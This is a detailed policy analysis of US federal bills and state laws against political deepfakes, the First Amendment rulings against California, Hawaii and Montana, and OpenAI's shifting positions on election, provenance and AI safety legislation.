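The FCC has done more, at least about phone calls. In February 2024, weeks after the Biden robocall, it ruled that AI-cloned voices count as "artificial" voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, so automated calls that use them generally need the recipient's prior consent. But the agency fined Kramer for using a misleading caller ID, not for using a cloned voice.

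The FCC also proposed in July 2024 that broadcasters, cable systems and satellite operators be required to disclose AI-generated content in political ads. The rule would not have covered online ads, where the agency has no comparable authority. Opponents in the Senate responded with a bill to stop the FCC from making or enforcing such rules. The bill reached the Senate's calendar on the same day that Fischer blocked Klobuchar's two bills, according to the Congressional Record's *Measure Placed on the Calendar--S. 4853* (2024). Brendan Carr, a commissioner who had opposed the FCC's proposal, became the agency's chairman in January 2025, and the agency appears to have done nothing further with the proposal.

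### The newer bills

Two bills from the summer of 2026 take other approaches. OpenAI published its endorsements in May, before either bill appeared.

The AI Ads Act would build on the FEC's existing power over fraudulent misrepresentation. Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Ro Khanna, both California Democrats, reintroduced it in late July, according to IANS's *US lawmakers move to ban deceptive AI ads* (2026). The bill would state explicitly that the prohibition covers material made wholly or partly with AI, and would remove the requirement that the misrepresentation concern something "damaging". It would also apply to anyone who falsely claimed to act for a candidate or for a political committee, real or invented. This would close the gap for independent groups and follows recommendations that FEC commissioners of both parties had made. Five advocacy groups supported the bill, including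 Public Citizen and Protect Democracy, but IANS mentions no AI company among its supporters.

It addresses only impersonation. A fake recording released as the candidate's own words should qualify, but it's less clear that a super PAC's ad would if the super PAC openly took responsibility for it.

The FAIR Elections Act would cover some of the false voting information that the Deceptive AI Act leaves out. Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon and four other Democrats introduced the *Fraudulent Artificial Intelligence Regulations (FAIR) Elections Act of 2026* on 11 June, two weeks after OpenAI's post. An earlier version died in the Rules Committee in 2024. The bill would ban false AI-generated election media and stop officials from using unverified databases of voter challenges to remove people from the voting rolls. Voter removal is a separate and very partisan dispute, and including it probably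 makes it harder to find Republican support for the AI provisions.

| Bill | What it would ban or require | Who would be bound | Who would enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deceptive AI Act | Bans knowingly distributing certain deepfakes of federal candidates, or any deceptive deepfake in ads about them | Nearly everyone | Candidates, in court, and almost certainly the FEC |
| Election Administrators Act | Requires voluntary guidelines on AI for election offices and a study of the 2024 elections | The EAC, consulting NIST | No enforcement provision |
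| AI Transparency in Elections Act | Requires a notice on political ads substantially made with AI | Sponsors of ads about federal candidates | The FEC, with fines of up to $50,000 per ad |
| AI Ads Act | Bans fraudulent misrepresentation of candidates and committees using AI | Anyone falsely claiming to act for them | Presumably the FEC, which enforces the existing prohibition |
| FAIR Elections Act | Bans distributing false AI-generated election media and restricts removals from voting rolls | Distributors of such media, and election officials | Probably not the FEC, since the bill's official title does not mention FECA |

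Public Citizen's Craig Holman told IANS that about 30 states had passed laws against deceptive AI in their own elections, up from the 18 that Klobuchar counted in 2024. Supporters of a federal law can cite this as evidence that such rules are popular in both parties, but Fischer could also use it to argue that the states are managing without Congress.

### The next Congress

The sponsors will have to start again in January 2027, with new bill numbers and new co-sponsor lists, and the committee's approval in 2024 will have no legal effect. They will also be without Klobuchar, who won the election for governor of Minnesota in November and takes office on 4 January, according to MPR News' *Amy Klobuchar is Minnesota's next governor. What happens to her Senate seat?* (2026). CBS News' *Governor-elect Amy Klobuchar indicates she'll appoint her temporary U.S. Senate successor* (2026) suggests that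 she will choose her own temporary replacement. If she waits until her inauguration to resign, she could still be a senator on the first day of the new Congress, but that would be too short a time to help pass a bill.

Her departure matters because she was the lead sponsor of both endorsed bills and of the disclaimer bill. Hawley, the lead Republican on the ban in 2024, or one of its Democratic supporters could take it over. Whoever fills her seat will probably have less experience of election law than she has as a former chair of the Rules Committee, and will face a special election in November 2027.

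In other respects the ban's prospects have improved. Democrats won at least 51 Senate seats, according to Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026), so they will choose the next chair of the Rules Committee. Alex Padilla of California is the first Democrat on the committee's roster and would normally become chair. He was on the committee when all its Democrats voted for the ban, so a new version could well get through committee too. But he also co-sponsors the FAIR Elections Act and might put that first.

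The full Senate is a bigger obstacle. With 51 Democrats, the Senate would need nine Republican votes to end debate. The ban had six sponsors across both parties when OpenAI first endorsed it, and every Republican known to have voted on it in committee voted no. The new majority leader could give it the floor vote it never got in 2024, but it would probably lose. If it passed, it would still need to pass the House and get President Trump's signature.

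The Election Administrators Act has a better chance, because Republicans have already voted for it and Mark Kelly, its other Democratic sponsor, will still be in the Senate. It could pass by unanimous consent if no senator objected, but its outdated study and the EAC's vacant commissioner seats would still need attention.

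## Whether the ban would survive the First Amendment

If Congress passed the Deceptive AI Act, somebody would probably sue to block it within days. Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, did this when California enacted a similar ban in September 2024. He won, and federal judges have since ruled against deepfake laws in Hawaii and Montana. The Deceptive AI Act is better drafted than those laws, but courts would probably still rule against it in its present form.

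### How the courts treat political lies

The First Amendment forbids Congress from abridging "the freedom of speech". Courts allow exceptions, but they are especially suspicious of content-based laws, which apply to speech because of its topic or message. The Deceptive AI Act is content-based because a judge would have to consider whom a video showed and whether it gave a false impression to decide whether it broke the ban.

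Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to such laws, a test that few laws pass. The government has to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning that no measure restricting less speech would achieve the same goal.

The leading case on lies is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). The Supreme Court ruled for Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board who had been prosecuted under federal law for falsely telling a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. Four justices rejected the idea that false statements as a class fall outside the First Amendment, and suggested that the government could publish a database of medal winners instead of prosecuting liars. Two more justices agreed with the result but applied a less demanding test. One of them, Stephen Breyer, warned that punishing lies is particularly dangerous in politics because a prosecution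 could change the result of an election.

The government can't punish a lie merely because the speaker knew it was false, but it can punish defamation and fraud, which courts have long treated as exceptions. Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. A politician who sues for it must also prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Fraud generally requires that somebody relied on a deliberate falsehood and lost something as a result.

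If a deepfake showed Dana Reyes, the imaginary Senate candidate, confessing to bribery, she could probably sue for defamation today. A fake of her promising to raise the retirement age would be harder to sue over, because an unpopular opinion is not usually disgraceful, even if it loses her votes. The Deceptive AI Act would make the most difference to fakes of this second kind, but the older First Amendment exceptions also support it least there.

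Courts have already applied *Alvarez* to campaign lies. In *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016), a federal appeals court struck down Ohio's laws against knowing or reckless falsehoods about candidates, partly because the laws covered immaterial statements and did not screen out frivolous complaints before an election. The Deceptive AI Act avoids the first problem because it covers only material deception.

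### What the states have passed

More than 30 states had laws on political deepfakes by June 2026, according to *Deepfake Laws Fracture as AI Giants Pledge Self-Regulation* (Mills, 2026). Most require a disclaimer. New Mexico and Mississippi, for example, require clear labels on AI-made political ads, while Colorado and Washington also require information embedded in the file. Maryland and Texas have broader prohibitions, and Maryland's applies all year. A few states give people a right over their own voice and likeness, under which a candidate can sue.

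The Deceptive AI Act counts as a prohibition because labelling the content is not in itself a defence. In this respect it is stricter than the Hawaii and Montana laws, which let people distribute a deepfake if they labelled it.

### California

California's law, AB 2839, banned "materially deceptive" audio and images of candidates that were "reasonably likely" to harm their reputation or electoral prospects. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024) reported that the ban applied for 120 days before an election. It also covered fakes of election officials, ballots and voting machines that might undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who received a prohibited fake could sue for damages, even against someone who had only reposted it. Satire was exempt if it carried a large label identifying it as manipulated.

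In July 2024, Elon Musk shared a video that Kohls had made with a clone of Kamala Harris's voice. The satirical website The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, who also posts political humour, later joined Kohls's case. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024. The law professor Eugene Volokh told The Washington Times (2024) that the case was the first test of a government effort to police political deepfakes.

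Mendez issued a final ruling for the plaintiffs in August 2025. In the *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), he found that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint, since it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that flattered one. He also found that it discriminated between speakers, because broadcasters and candidates had easier rules than Kohls did.

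California compared its law to the rules on defamation and fraud. Mendez rejected the comparison because the law required only likely harm, and because a candidate's "electoral prospects" are much vaguer than a reputation. His biggest objection was that the law let almost anyone sue and so "act as a censorship czar".

He accepted that the state had a compelling interest in honest elections, citing research on deepfakes and the Biden robocall. But he held that California had not shown why milder measures would fail. It could have relied on existing privacy, copyright and defamation law, paid for public education, or encouraged fact-checking such as X's Community Notes. He also held that the label for satire was compelled speech. He wrote that it "would kill the joke", and in many videos it would have filled the whole screen.

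Finally, he found the law too vague. A fake of a candidate calling for open borders might please her own supporters and anger everyone else, so nobody could know in advance whether it would harm her. When he asked the state's lawyer whether the Harris video broke the law, the lawyer took no position.

Mendez's order bars California from enforcing AB 2839 against the people who sued, but not against anyone else. The state did not appeal the 2024 injunction, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls. It is unclear whether the state has appealed the final ruling. Mendez's separate ruling on AB 2655, the law on platforms, did not decide the First Amendment question, as Legal Newsline reported.

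### Hawaii

Hawaii's Act 191 made it an offence to "recklessly distribute" deceptive media while disregarding the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people voted. It applied from February of each election year until the general election. Even a first violation was a crime, a petty misdemeanor. People depicted in a fake, other candidates and groups representing voters could also sue.

The Babylon Bee challenged this law as well, with Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident with about 7,500 Facebook followers. O'Brien wanted to post AI images of Governor Josh Green holding signs such as "Free speech is cancelled". The state argued that nobody would believe satire, so the law would not cover it. But people had mistaken The Babylon Bee's articles for real news, and O'Brien's pictures looked very much like the governor.

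On 30 January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park permanently barred Hawaii from enforcing the law. Her ruling for the US District Court for the District of Hawaii, *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), followed much of Mendez's reasoning. She agreed that the state's interest was compelling, although its legislature had apparently not considered any deepfakes that had affected an election. But she found that the law was not narrowly tailored. The state's own expert thought that media literacy would help people spot deepfakes, and objected mainly that teaching it would cost more than a ban. Park answered that a state may not give up free speech for efficiency.

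She also found the law far too broad. It covered anything made with "digital technology", a term it did not define, and the state's lawyer conceded that it could apply to a direct message that only one person saw. The word "risk" made it vague, because speakers had to guess what their posts might do, and officials could do the same when deciding whom to prosecute.

The ruling suggests that allowing a disclaimer may not protect a law from a First Amendment challenge. Park applied strict scrutiny to Act 191 even though it let anyone avoid liability with a disclaimer, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) described it as a disclaimer law. Hawaii's attorney general told Fox News Digital that the office was reviewing the decision, according to Nelson, and it is unclear whether the state appealed.

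### Montana

Montana's 2025 law applied to AI content that depicted a candidate or party with "intent to injure" their reputation "or otherwise deceive a voter". MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) reports that campaigns could not run ads with such content within 60 days of an election without a disclaimer.

Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, and a political committee called Accountability in State Government had sent voters AI-made pictures of state legislators. According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), some pictures showed legislators with pride flags and pronoun pins, and one showed a legislator pumping ten-dollar bills out of a petrol pump. The pictures were meant to criticise the legislators' votes, and few people would probably mistake the one with the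 money for a real photograph, but the candidates and their allies complained to the state.

Just before the hearing, the state's election regulator concluded that the mailers were satire and said he would dismiss the complaints, according to the same group's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026). Judge Susan Watters nevertheless blocked enforcement against Bartel and the committee on 16 September 2026. She found that they had good reason to fear enforcement because of what had happened during the primary (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, 2026).

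The ruling is preliminary and protects only these plaintiffs. One ground was apparently viewpoint discrimination (Manney, 2026, *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies*), which would make sense because the law singled out content meant to damage a reputation. It is unclear whether the state has appealed.

### Minnesota

Minnesota's ban is still in force. It is also the most similar to the Deceptive AI Act, since it covers people who knowingly spread deepfakes to hurt a candidate or influence an election.

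Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, asked for an injunction and lost. On 9 February 2026 the federal appeals court for the region upheld the denial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Franson had waited 16 months after the law passed, so the judges doubted that her request was urgent. The ruling is almost no evidence of whether Minnesota's ban is constitutional, and opponents of a federal ban could avoid the same problem by suing promptly.

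X has also sued. The trial judge put its First Amendment claims on hold until the Kohls appeal was over (internetcases, *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*, 2025). She later rejected its Section 230 claim because X had not shown that it ever distributes deepfakes to influence an election (MediaPost, *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*). A platform challenging the Deceptive AI Act's candidate rule could fail for the same reason. A satirist or a campaign would find it much easier to show that the ban threatened them.

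### How far the rulings bind other courts

No federal appeals court appears to have decided whether a state may ban election deepfakes. The rulings against California, Hawaii and Montana all come from trial judges, whose decisions other judges don't have to follow.

The rulings also aren't fully independent of one another. All three states are in the Ninth Circuit, so their federal trial judges follow the same appeals court's precedents, and Park quoted Mendez's opinion repeatedly. The Babylon Bee was a plaintiff in two of the cases, and the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute worked on two. The plaintiffs also built their cases on favorable examples, mostly jokes and obvious symbolism. A judge whose first case on such a law involved a cloned voice telling people not to vote might be more sympathetic to the law.

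Still, opponents of a federal ban could likewise sue in the Ninth Circuit, and they would probably pick a comedian as the lead plaintiff.

### The bill beside the laws that lost

| | Deceptive AI Act | California's AB 2839 | Hawaii's Act 191 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State of mind | Knowledge | Knowing distribution, with knowledge or reckless disregard of falsity | Recklessness |
| Harm | Not required | Likely harm to reputation or electoral prospects | Risk of harm to a candidate or of changing votes |
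| Satire | Exempt | Exempt if labelled | Not exempt |
| Who can sue | Candidates shown in the deepfake or its subject | The government and anyone who received it | State officials, people depicted, candidates and voters' groups |
| Technology | Machine learning | Any digital creation or alteration | AI or any "digital technology" |
| When it applies | As long as the person is a candidate | From 120 days before an election | February to the general election in even years |

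The satire exception is the bill's clearest improvement. It doesn't depend on a label, so Mendez's complaint that labels ruin jokes would not apply. OpenAI was therefore partly right when it said in 2024 that the bill's exceptions protect First Amendment rights, although a comedian would still have to persuade a judge that a realistic fake was satire.

The exceptions for news organisations help the bill less. Mendez and Park both objected to the state laws' easier rules for broadcasters, and the Deceptive AI Act has separate rules for broadcasters, publications and everyone else. The bill also compels speech by requiring notices from news outlets, even if most editors would willingly add them. By the time OpenAI endorsed the bill again in 2026, two courts had struck down state laws that also had exceptions.

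The bill also does better on who can sue. Mendez suggested that a state could limit lawsuits to "political candidates actually harmed", as in defamation law, and the Deceptive AI Act partly does this by letting only candidates sue. But anyone could still file a complaint with the FEC, so a critic might face an official inquiry started by a political opponent. The FEC's four-vote rule would stop many weak complaints from getting far, but the person accused might already have paid a lawyer to respond.

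The Deceptive AI Act has no harm requirement, which has mixed effects on its chances under the First Amendment. The California and Montana laws favoured flattering fakes over hostile ones, but the Act covers both, so its wording doesn't discriminate by viewpoint. Judges also don't have to predict whether a video will lose somebody votes. But defamation and fraud are exceptions to the First Amendment largely because they cause real harm. Without a harm requirement, the government would find it harder to argue that the ban just extends those exceptions.

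The Deceptive AI Act wouldn't completely avoid the viewpoint problem either. Hawaii's law also covered fakes that helped a candidate, but Park noted that nobody would sue over a fake that improved their chances. Only candidates could sue under the Act, so its lawsuits would be just as one-sided.

The knowledge requirement is stricter than Hawaii's recklessness standard, but it wouldn't save the ban on its own, because Alvarez won his case even though he knew he had no medal. The requirement of clear and convincing evidence wouldn't be enough on its own either. Politicians must meet the same standard to prove a speaker's state of mind in a defamation case, and it should discourage weak lawsuits, but AB 2839 had it too, and Mendez did not mention it in his opinion.

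The bill's wide reach would hurt it in court. The candidate rule covers unpaid posts and probably even a clip sent to one friend, the sort of coverage that troubled Park. Senator Fischer slightly overstated her case when she said there was no precedent for restricting unpaid political speech, since FECA's existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies even when no money is spent. But that ban is mostly about campaigns, so her objection is strong for ordinary citizens.

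Injunctions, the bill's most useful remedy, pose a separate problem because courts are especially reluctant to stop speech before a full trial. Mendez criticised AB 2839 for its "far-reaching prior restraints". A judge could uphold damages after a trial and still refuse an injunction in the last two weeks of a campaign.

### The argument from impersonation

The bill's supporters have a reasonable answer to *Alvarez*. Protect Democracy pointed out in its letter of 15 May 2024 to the Rules Committee that the Supreme Court had spoken approvingly of laws against impersonating government officials. The group "especially" welcomed the bill's effort to stop malicious impersonations of candidates. Public Citizen's 2023 petition to the FEC on fraudulent misrepresentation relied on a related idea.

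People who defend the right to lie in politics worry mainly about officials deciding which political claims are true. Jeff Kosseff of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, said after the first California ruling that laws against political falsehoods often face "insurmountable hurdles, and for good reason" (quoted in Brassil). The best argument for the ban is that a judge can decide whether Reyes made a recording without deciding whether her policies are good, or even what they are. The ban would also leave her opponent free to write the same lie about her in a leaflet.

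Opponents can reply that most deepfake ads are not really impersonation, since sponsors such as the NRSC put their own names on them. In EPIC's *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025), the privacy group and Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic compared California's AB 2839 to laws against impersonating officials and misusing a person's likeness, but Mendez noted that they conceded the statute "sweeps more broadly".

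The Deceptive AI Act fits the analogy better, particularly its candidate rule, which covers only fakes of candidates. The advertising rule fits less well because it would also cover an ad with an invented business partner. Both rules cover doctored footage as well as invented speech. For doctored footage, a judge would have to decide whether it gives a "fundamentally different" impression from the original, which can turn into an argument about what the candidate really meant. Paxton's ad about Talarico, which mixed real remarks with altered ones, would lead to this argument.

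The Campaign Legal Center's *CLC Letter of Support for Senate Markup of Bipartisan AI Legislation* (2024) strongly supported the ban and the two other bills on the agenda. Protect Democracy was more cautious and encouraged the committee to keep tailoring the ban to "the most harmful fraudulent activity".

### Whether something milder would work

The government could probably show a compelling interest, which is the first half of strict scrutiny. Protect Democracy argued that the Supreme Court has long recognised such an interest in protecting voters from confusion, and both Mendez and Park agreed. Congress could also cite the many deepfakes of 2026, although opponents would answer that there is little evidence the deepfakes changed votes.

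Narrow tailoring is much harder to show. Civil-liberties lawyers would ask why existing law isn't enough. The *Memorandum in support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) made this argument when it said California had ignored less restrictive alternatives, and Fischer made a similar point about state laws on fraud and defamation. Supporters can fairly reply that a defamation case may take years, and that a fake can lose a candidate votes without damaging her reputation in the legal sense. But California and Hawaii lost largely because they had not proved that the alternatives would fail, and Congress would need hearings and evidence to prove it.

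The next alternative to a ban would be counter-speech. Hawaii's expert testified that deepfakes are memorable and spread too quickly for corrections to catch up, and the other side's expert replied that the same is true of written lies. Talarico's campaign would help the challengers, because he answered the fakes with his own ads and won. His example is weaker evidence against a ban on fakes released the night before an election, when there is no time to answer.

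Klobuchar's own disclaimer bill is the alternative that is hardest for the ban's defenders to answer. The Supreme Court has upheld disclosure rules for campaign ads, and Protect Democracy described mandatory AI disclosures as a way to respond "without censoring or suppressing speech". A lawyer challenging the ban would quote that description. Mendez held that strict scrutiny can also apply to compelled labels, but his case involved satirists. A short notice on a paid campaign ad would be easier to defend, and California's separate rule requiring campaigns to disclose their use of AI remained law when he blocked AB 2839.

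Supporters could answer with Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, which suggest that warnings only partly work. The states lacked this kind of evidence. But the experiments may be too small to persuade a judge, and they wouldn't explain why the bill treats labelled and unlabelled deepfakes alike when the label is too small to change what a viewer believes.

### What a court might leave standing

Challengers could ask a court for an order protecting only themselves, as in Montana, rather than one striking down the whole section. To defeat the ban entirely, they would normally have to show that its unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its legitimate ones. The Deceptive AI Act has a better chance on this test than Hawaii's law did, because it exempts satire and covers less technology. Applying the ban to a robocall like the Biden one would be a strong example of a legitimate use.

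FECA also provides that if a court strikes down one part of the law, the rest survives. A court might therefore uphold the ban for paid ads that fake a candidate and strike it down for unpaid posts and private messages. The wording of the advertising rule has some support in *McConnell v. FEC* (2003), where the Supreme Court found that terms such as "support" and "attack" were clear enough, at least for political parties.

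Congress could improve the bill's chances by narrowing it. It could make prominent labels a complete defence, exclude private messages, or require the candidate to prove an actual injury of the kind recognised in defamation or fraud cases. Each change would also leave more deepfakes outside the ban. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, called Hawaii's law "overly broad", a criticism that would be harder to make of a ban limited to unlabelled paid ads.

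A federal ban on lies about how to vote would be much more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. Mendez suggested that California could ban demonstrably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting, and in 2018 the Supreme Court wrote that it did not doubt a state's power to prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about voting procedures. Congress could therefore most easily ban deepfakes such as one of a county clerk announcing that the election has moved to Wednesday, but the Deceptive AI Act doesn't cover them.

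## OpenAI's positions on other AI legislation

In the policy agenda it published on 3 June, a week after endorsing the Deceptive AI Act, OpenAI (2026) supported prohibitions on "intentionally distributing AI-generated content to mislead voters". Such a law would come closer than the Act to covering lies about how to vote. It could cover an AI clone of a county clerk announcing the wrong election day, or a fabricated news article. But violations would be harder to prove, because the law would require an intention to mislead, while the Deceptive AI Act requires only that the distributor know the media is fake.

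OpenAI also supported disclosure requirements for "certain AI-generated political advertising and campaign communications", which is the approach of Klobuchar's disclaimer bill. But the agenda doesn't name that or any other election bill, so it helped the sponsors of disclaimer bills much less than an endorsement would have.

### Provenance rules

The agenda also goes further than the two election bills by supporting laws that would apply to OpenAI itself. These laws would require AI tools to put provenance signals, such as C2PA data, in the audiovisual content they generate. OpenAI already marks its images, so part of the cost of such a law would fall on competitors that don't.

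OpenAI had taken a similar position in California in 2024, when it supported AB 3211. That bill would have required AI companies to put provenance data in synthetic images, video and audio, and large platforms to show it to users. It did not pass before the session ended. The California AI Transparency Act, a narrower law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the same year, requires the largest AI providers to mark such content and offer a free detection tool. It was due to apply from August 2026, so the checking tool OpenAI previewed in May was partly something the law would soon have required.

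On 11 June, OpenAI announced its support for the European Commission's code of practice on marking AI-generated content, which helps companies meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) promises that the company will comply with the requirements that apply to its products. It also repeats OpenAI's warnings about the limits of provenance and adds that labels help only where people see them. OpenAI therefore asked for the code to stay flexible as regulators implement it. These limits are real, but OpenAI would also spend less on complying with a more flexible code.

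### The NO FAKES Act

OpenAI has backed the NO FAKES Act, which would give everyone a property right in their own voice and likeness, more often than any other deepfake bill. It supported the bill when senators introduced it in the summer of 2024, according to Firstpost's *US Senators introduce bill that makes creating deepfakes illegal* (2024), and again when they reintroduced it in April 2025, as Tubefilter (2025) reported. The latest version came out on 20 May 2026, a week before OpenAI's election post. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the company was "all in" on it, according to the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026). Klobuchar is one of the bill's four lead Senate sponsors.

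The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would make it unlawful to knowingly distribute a highly realistic digital replica of someone without permission. For many victims of election deepfakes, it would be more useful than the Deceptive AI Act. If a man cloned a county clerk's voice and posted the clip, she would have no claim under the Deceptive AI Act. Under the NO FAKES Act, she could claim $5,000 from him without proving any loss, or her actual damages if they were higher. An organisation that distributed the clip would owe at least $25,000. If the man had posted anonymously, she could obtain a subpoena ordering the platform to identify him.

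This bill would require much more of platforms. Once a victim sent a valid notice, a site built around users' uploads would have to remove the replica and any later uploads that matched it. Section 230 would not protect the site, because it does not cover intellectual property laws, and the bill's text classifies it as one. Labelling the clip as AI-made would not be a defence.

Attack ads might still be exempt, because the bill allows replicas used "consistent with the public interest in bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody". The NRSC could argue that its video of Chuck Schumer was criticism, although a court might doubt that fabricating his grin served the public interest. It would be hard to describe a replica that gives a false voting date as criticism.

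The bill would require very little of OpenAI. A company that offers an AI tool would be liable only if the tool were primarily designed to copy specific people without permission, had little other commercial use, or were marketed for that purpose. ChatGPT fits none of these descriptions. The bill would also protect OpenAI, because the maker of a general-purpose tool could not be liable, directly or indirectly, merely because a customer used it to make and distribute a replica. OpenAI would have takedown duties only if it ran a service that mostly showed users' uploads to the public.

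The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Four senators raised concerns, mostly about free speech. One of them, Alex Padilla, may soon chair the committee that handles the election bills. The industry group NetChoice warned that the bill's penalties for platforms, which reach $750,000 per work, would lead them to remove lawful material.

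OpenAI endorsed the DEFIANCE Act, a bill on sexual deepfakes, that month. The bill's sponsors announced that OpenAI was the first AI company to do so, MLex reported. Like the ban on election deepfakes, the bill would impose no design or labelling requirements on AI companies.

### From SB 1047 to audits in Illinois

Laws on the safety of AI models put their duties on the developers, and OpenAI's record on them is less consistent.

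In 2024, OpenAI endorsed three Senate bills that would have placed almost no burden on it. According to McKay's *OpenAI Backs Three Key Senate AI Bills*, they would have set up a federal AI Safety Institute, paid for AI education, and given researchers access to computing power and data. McKay thought OpenAI might be trying to build public trust and avoid stricter laws later.

In 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models, including OpenAI, to write safety plans, build in a way to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors. The state attorney general could have sued developers over serious harm. OpenAI argued in a letter to the legislature that the bill would hamper the industry's growth, according to The Verge Today, which also reported that Anthropic eventually backed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

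The next California bill, SB 53, dropped most of this. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. In an August 2025 letter, while the legislature was considering the bill, OpenAI (2025) asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed up to a parallel set of rules, such as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models. A fuller quotation of the letter in PYMNTS shows that OpenAI had announced the week before that it intended to sign the EU code. It was also already working with the federal government on testing. If California had agreed, SB 53 might have required almost nothing new of OpenAI.

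New York's RAISE Act followed at the end of 2025. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an AI safety group, told Politico that OpenAI had consistently worked to weaken both California bills and had watered down New York's, mainly by pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to copy California (Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*). Calvin is not neutral, since OpenAI subpoenaed him in 2025 over his work on SB 53. But Lehane also told Politico that OpenAI's lobbyists had particular success in shaping both laws through the governors. Newsom's office denied that any one stakeholder had engineered his decisions.

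*OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI now supports both laws and has pushed to toughen SB 53, which it originally opposed. A company's support for a law is much less impressive when it comes after the company has helped soften it.

OpenAI's position in Illinois is better evidence of a change. In May 2026, about the time of the election post, it endorsed the state's SB 315, which has rules like California's and New York's but also requires third-party audits. Calvin had expected OpenAI to push for the same law without the audits, and said that its approach in Illinois looked "more like a deliberate reset". OpenAI also supported independent audits in a bill being considered in Massachusetts.

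### "Reverse federalism"

Lehane calls this strategy reverse federalism. If enough large states pass matching laws, they create a national standard in practice, and Congress can later write it into federal law. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wrote in July that the states should all require published safety frameworks and risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned that adding further requirements risked "policy creep", which would confuse consumers and take money away from safety, especially at small companies.

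Lehane told Politico that he was modelling this plan on the technology industry's success with data privacy, where lobbyists had secured nearly identical laws in many states. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as giveaways to the industry, particularly because they prevented people from suing. Politico judged that the AI safety laws OpenAI favoured were likewise weak and created little new liability.

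Lehane replied that OpenAI wanted fairly strong rules because government oversight "gives confidence to the public" about AI. OpenAI has a commercial reason to want that confidence, but matching laws across states would also make its costs predictable and make it harder for any one state to demand much more.

### What OpenAI backed in September

On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory federal safety rules and endorsed four more California bills. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) admitted that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of them, and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in what AI models could do.

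Only one of the four, SB 1119, would directly regulate a product like ChatGPT. It would require companies to check users' ages, assess risks, commission independent audits, provide parental controls and protect children from harmful content if children use their companion chatbots. OpenAI already had some of these protections in its version of ChatGPT for teenagers, but the audits and age checks would still be a burden.

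The other three bills put their main duties on parties other than OpenAI. AB 1864 would require companies that sell synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, to follow federal screening standards, to prevent people from using AI to help create a dangerous pathogen and then ordering the parts. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence. SB 813 would have a California agency designate independent organisations to assess AI risks. The last two matter to OpenAI because audits of the company would be of little use without qualified auditors. But as OpenAI described them, neither bill alone would require it to hire an auditor.

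OpenAI also endorsed the bills late, after all four had passed the legislature. According to Stanciuc, Newsom signed two of them the day before Lehane's post, which described all four as still on their way to him. The two were presumably SB 813 and AB 1405, which he had recently enacted, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

On 15 September, Lehane told a roundtable with lawmakers that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment of AI companies.

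The bill's heaviest duties would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). OpenAI would almost certainly qualify. Such developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess them and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the assessor would have to report at least every six months, and the developer would have 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems. The developer would then have to publish a redacted copy of the report. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day.

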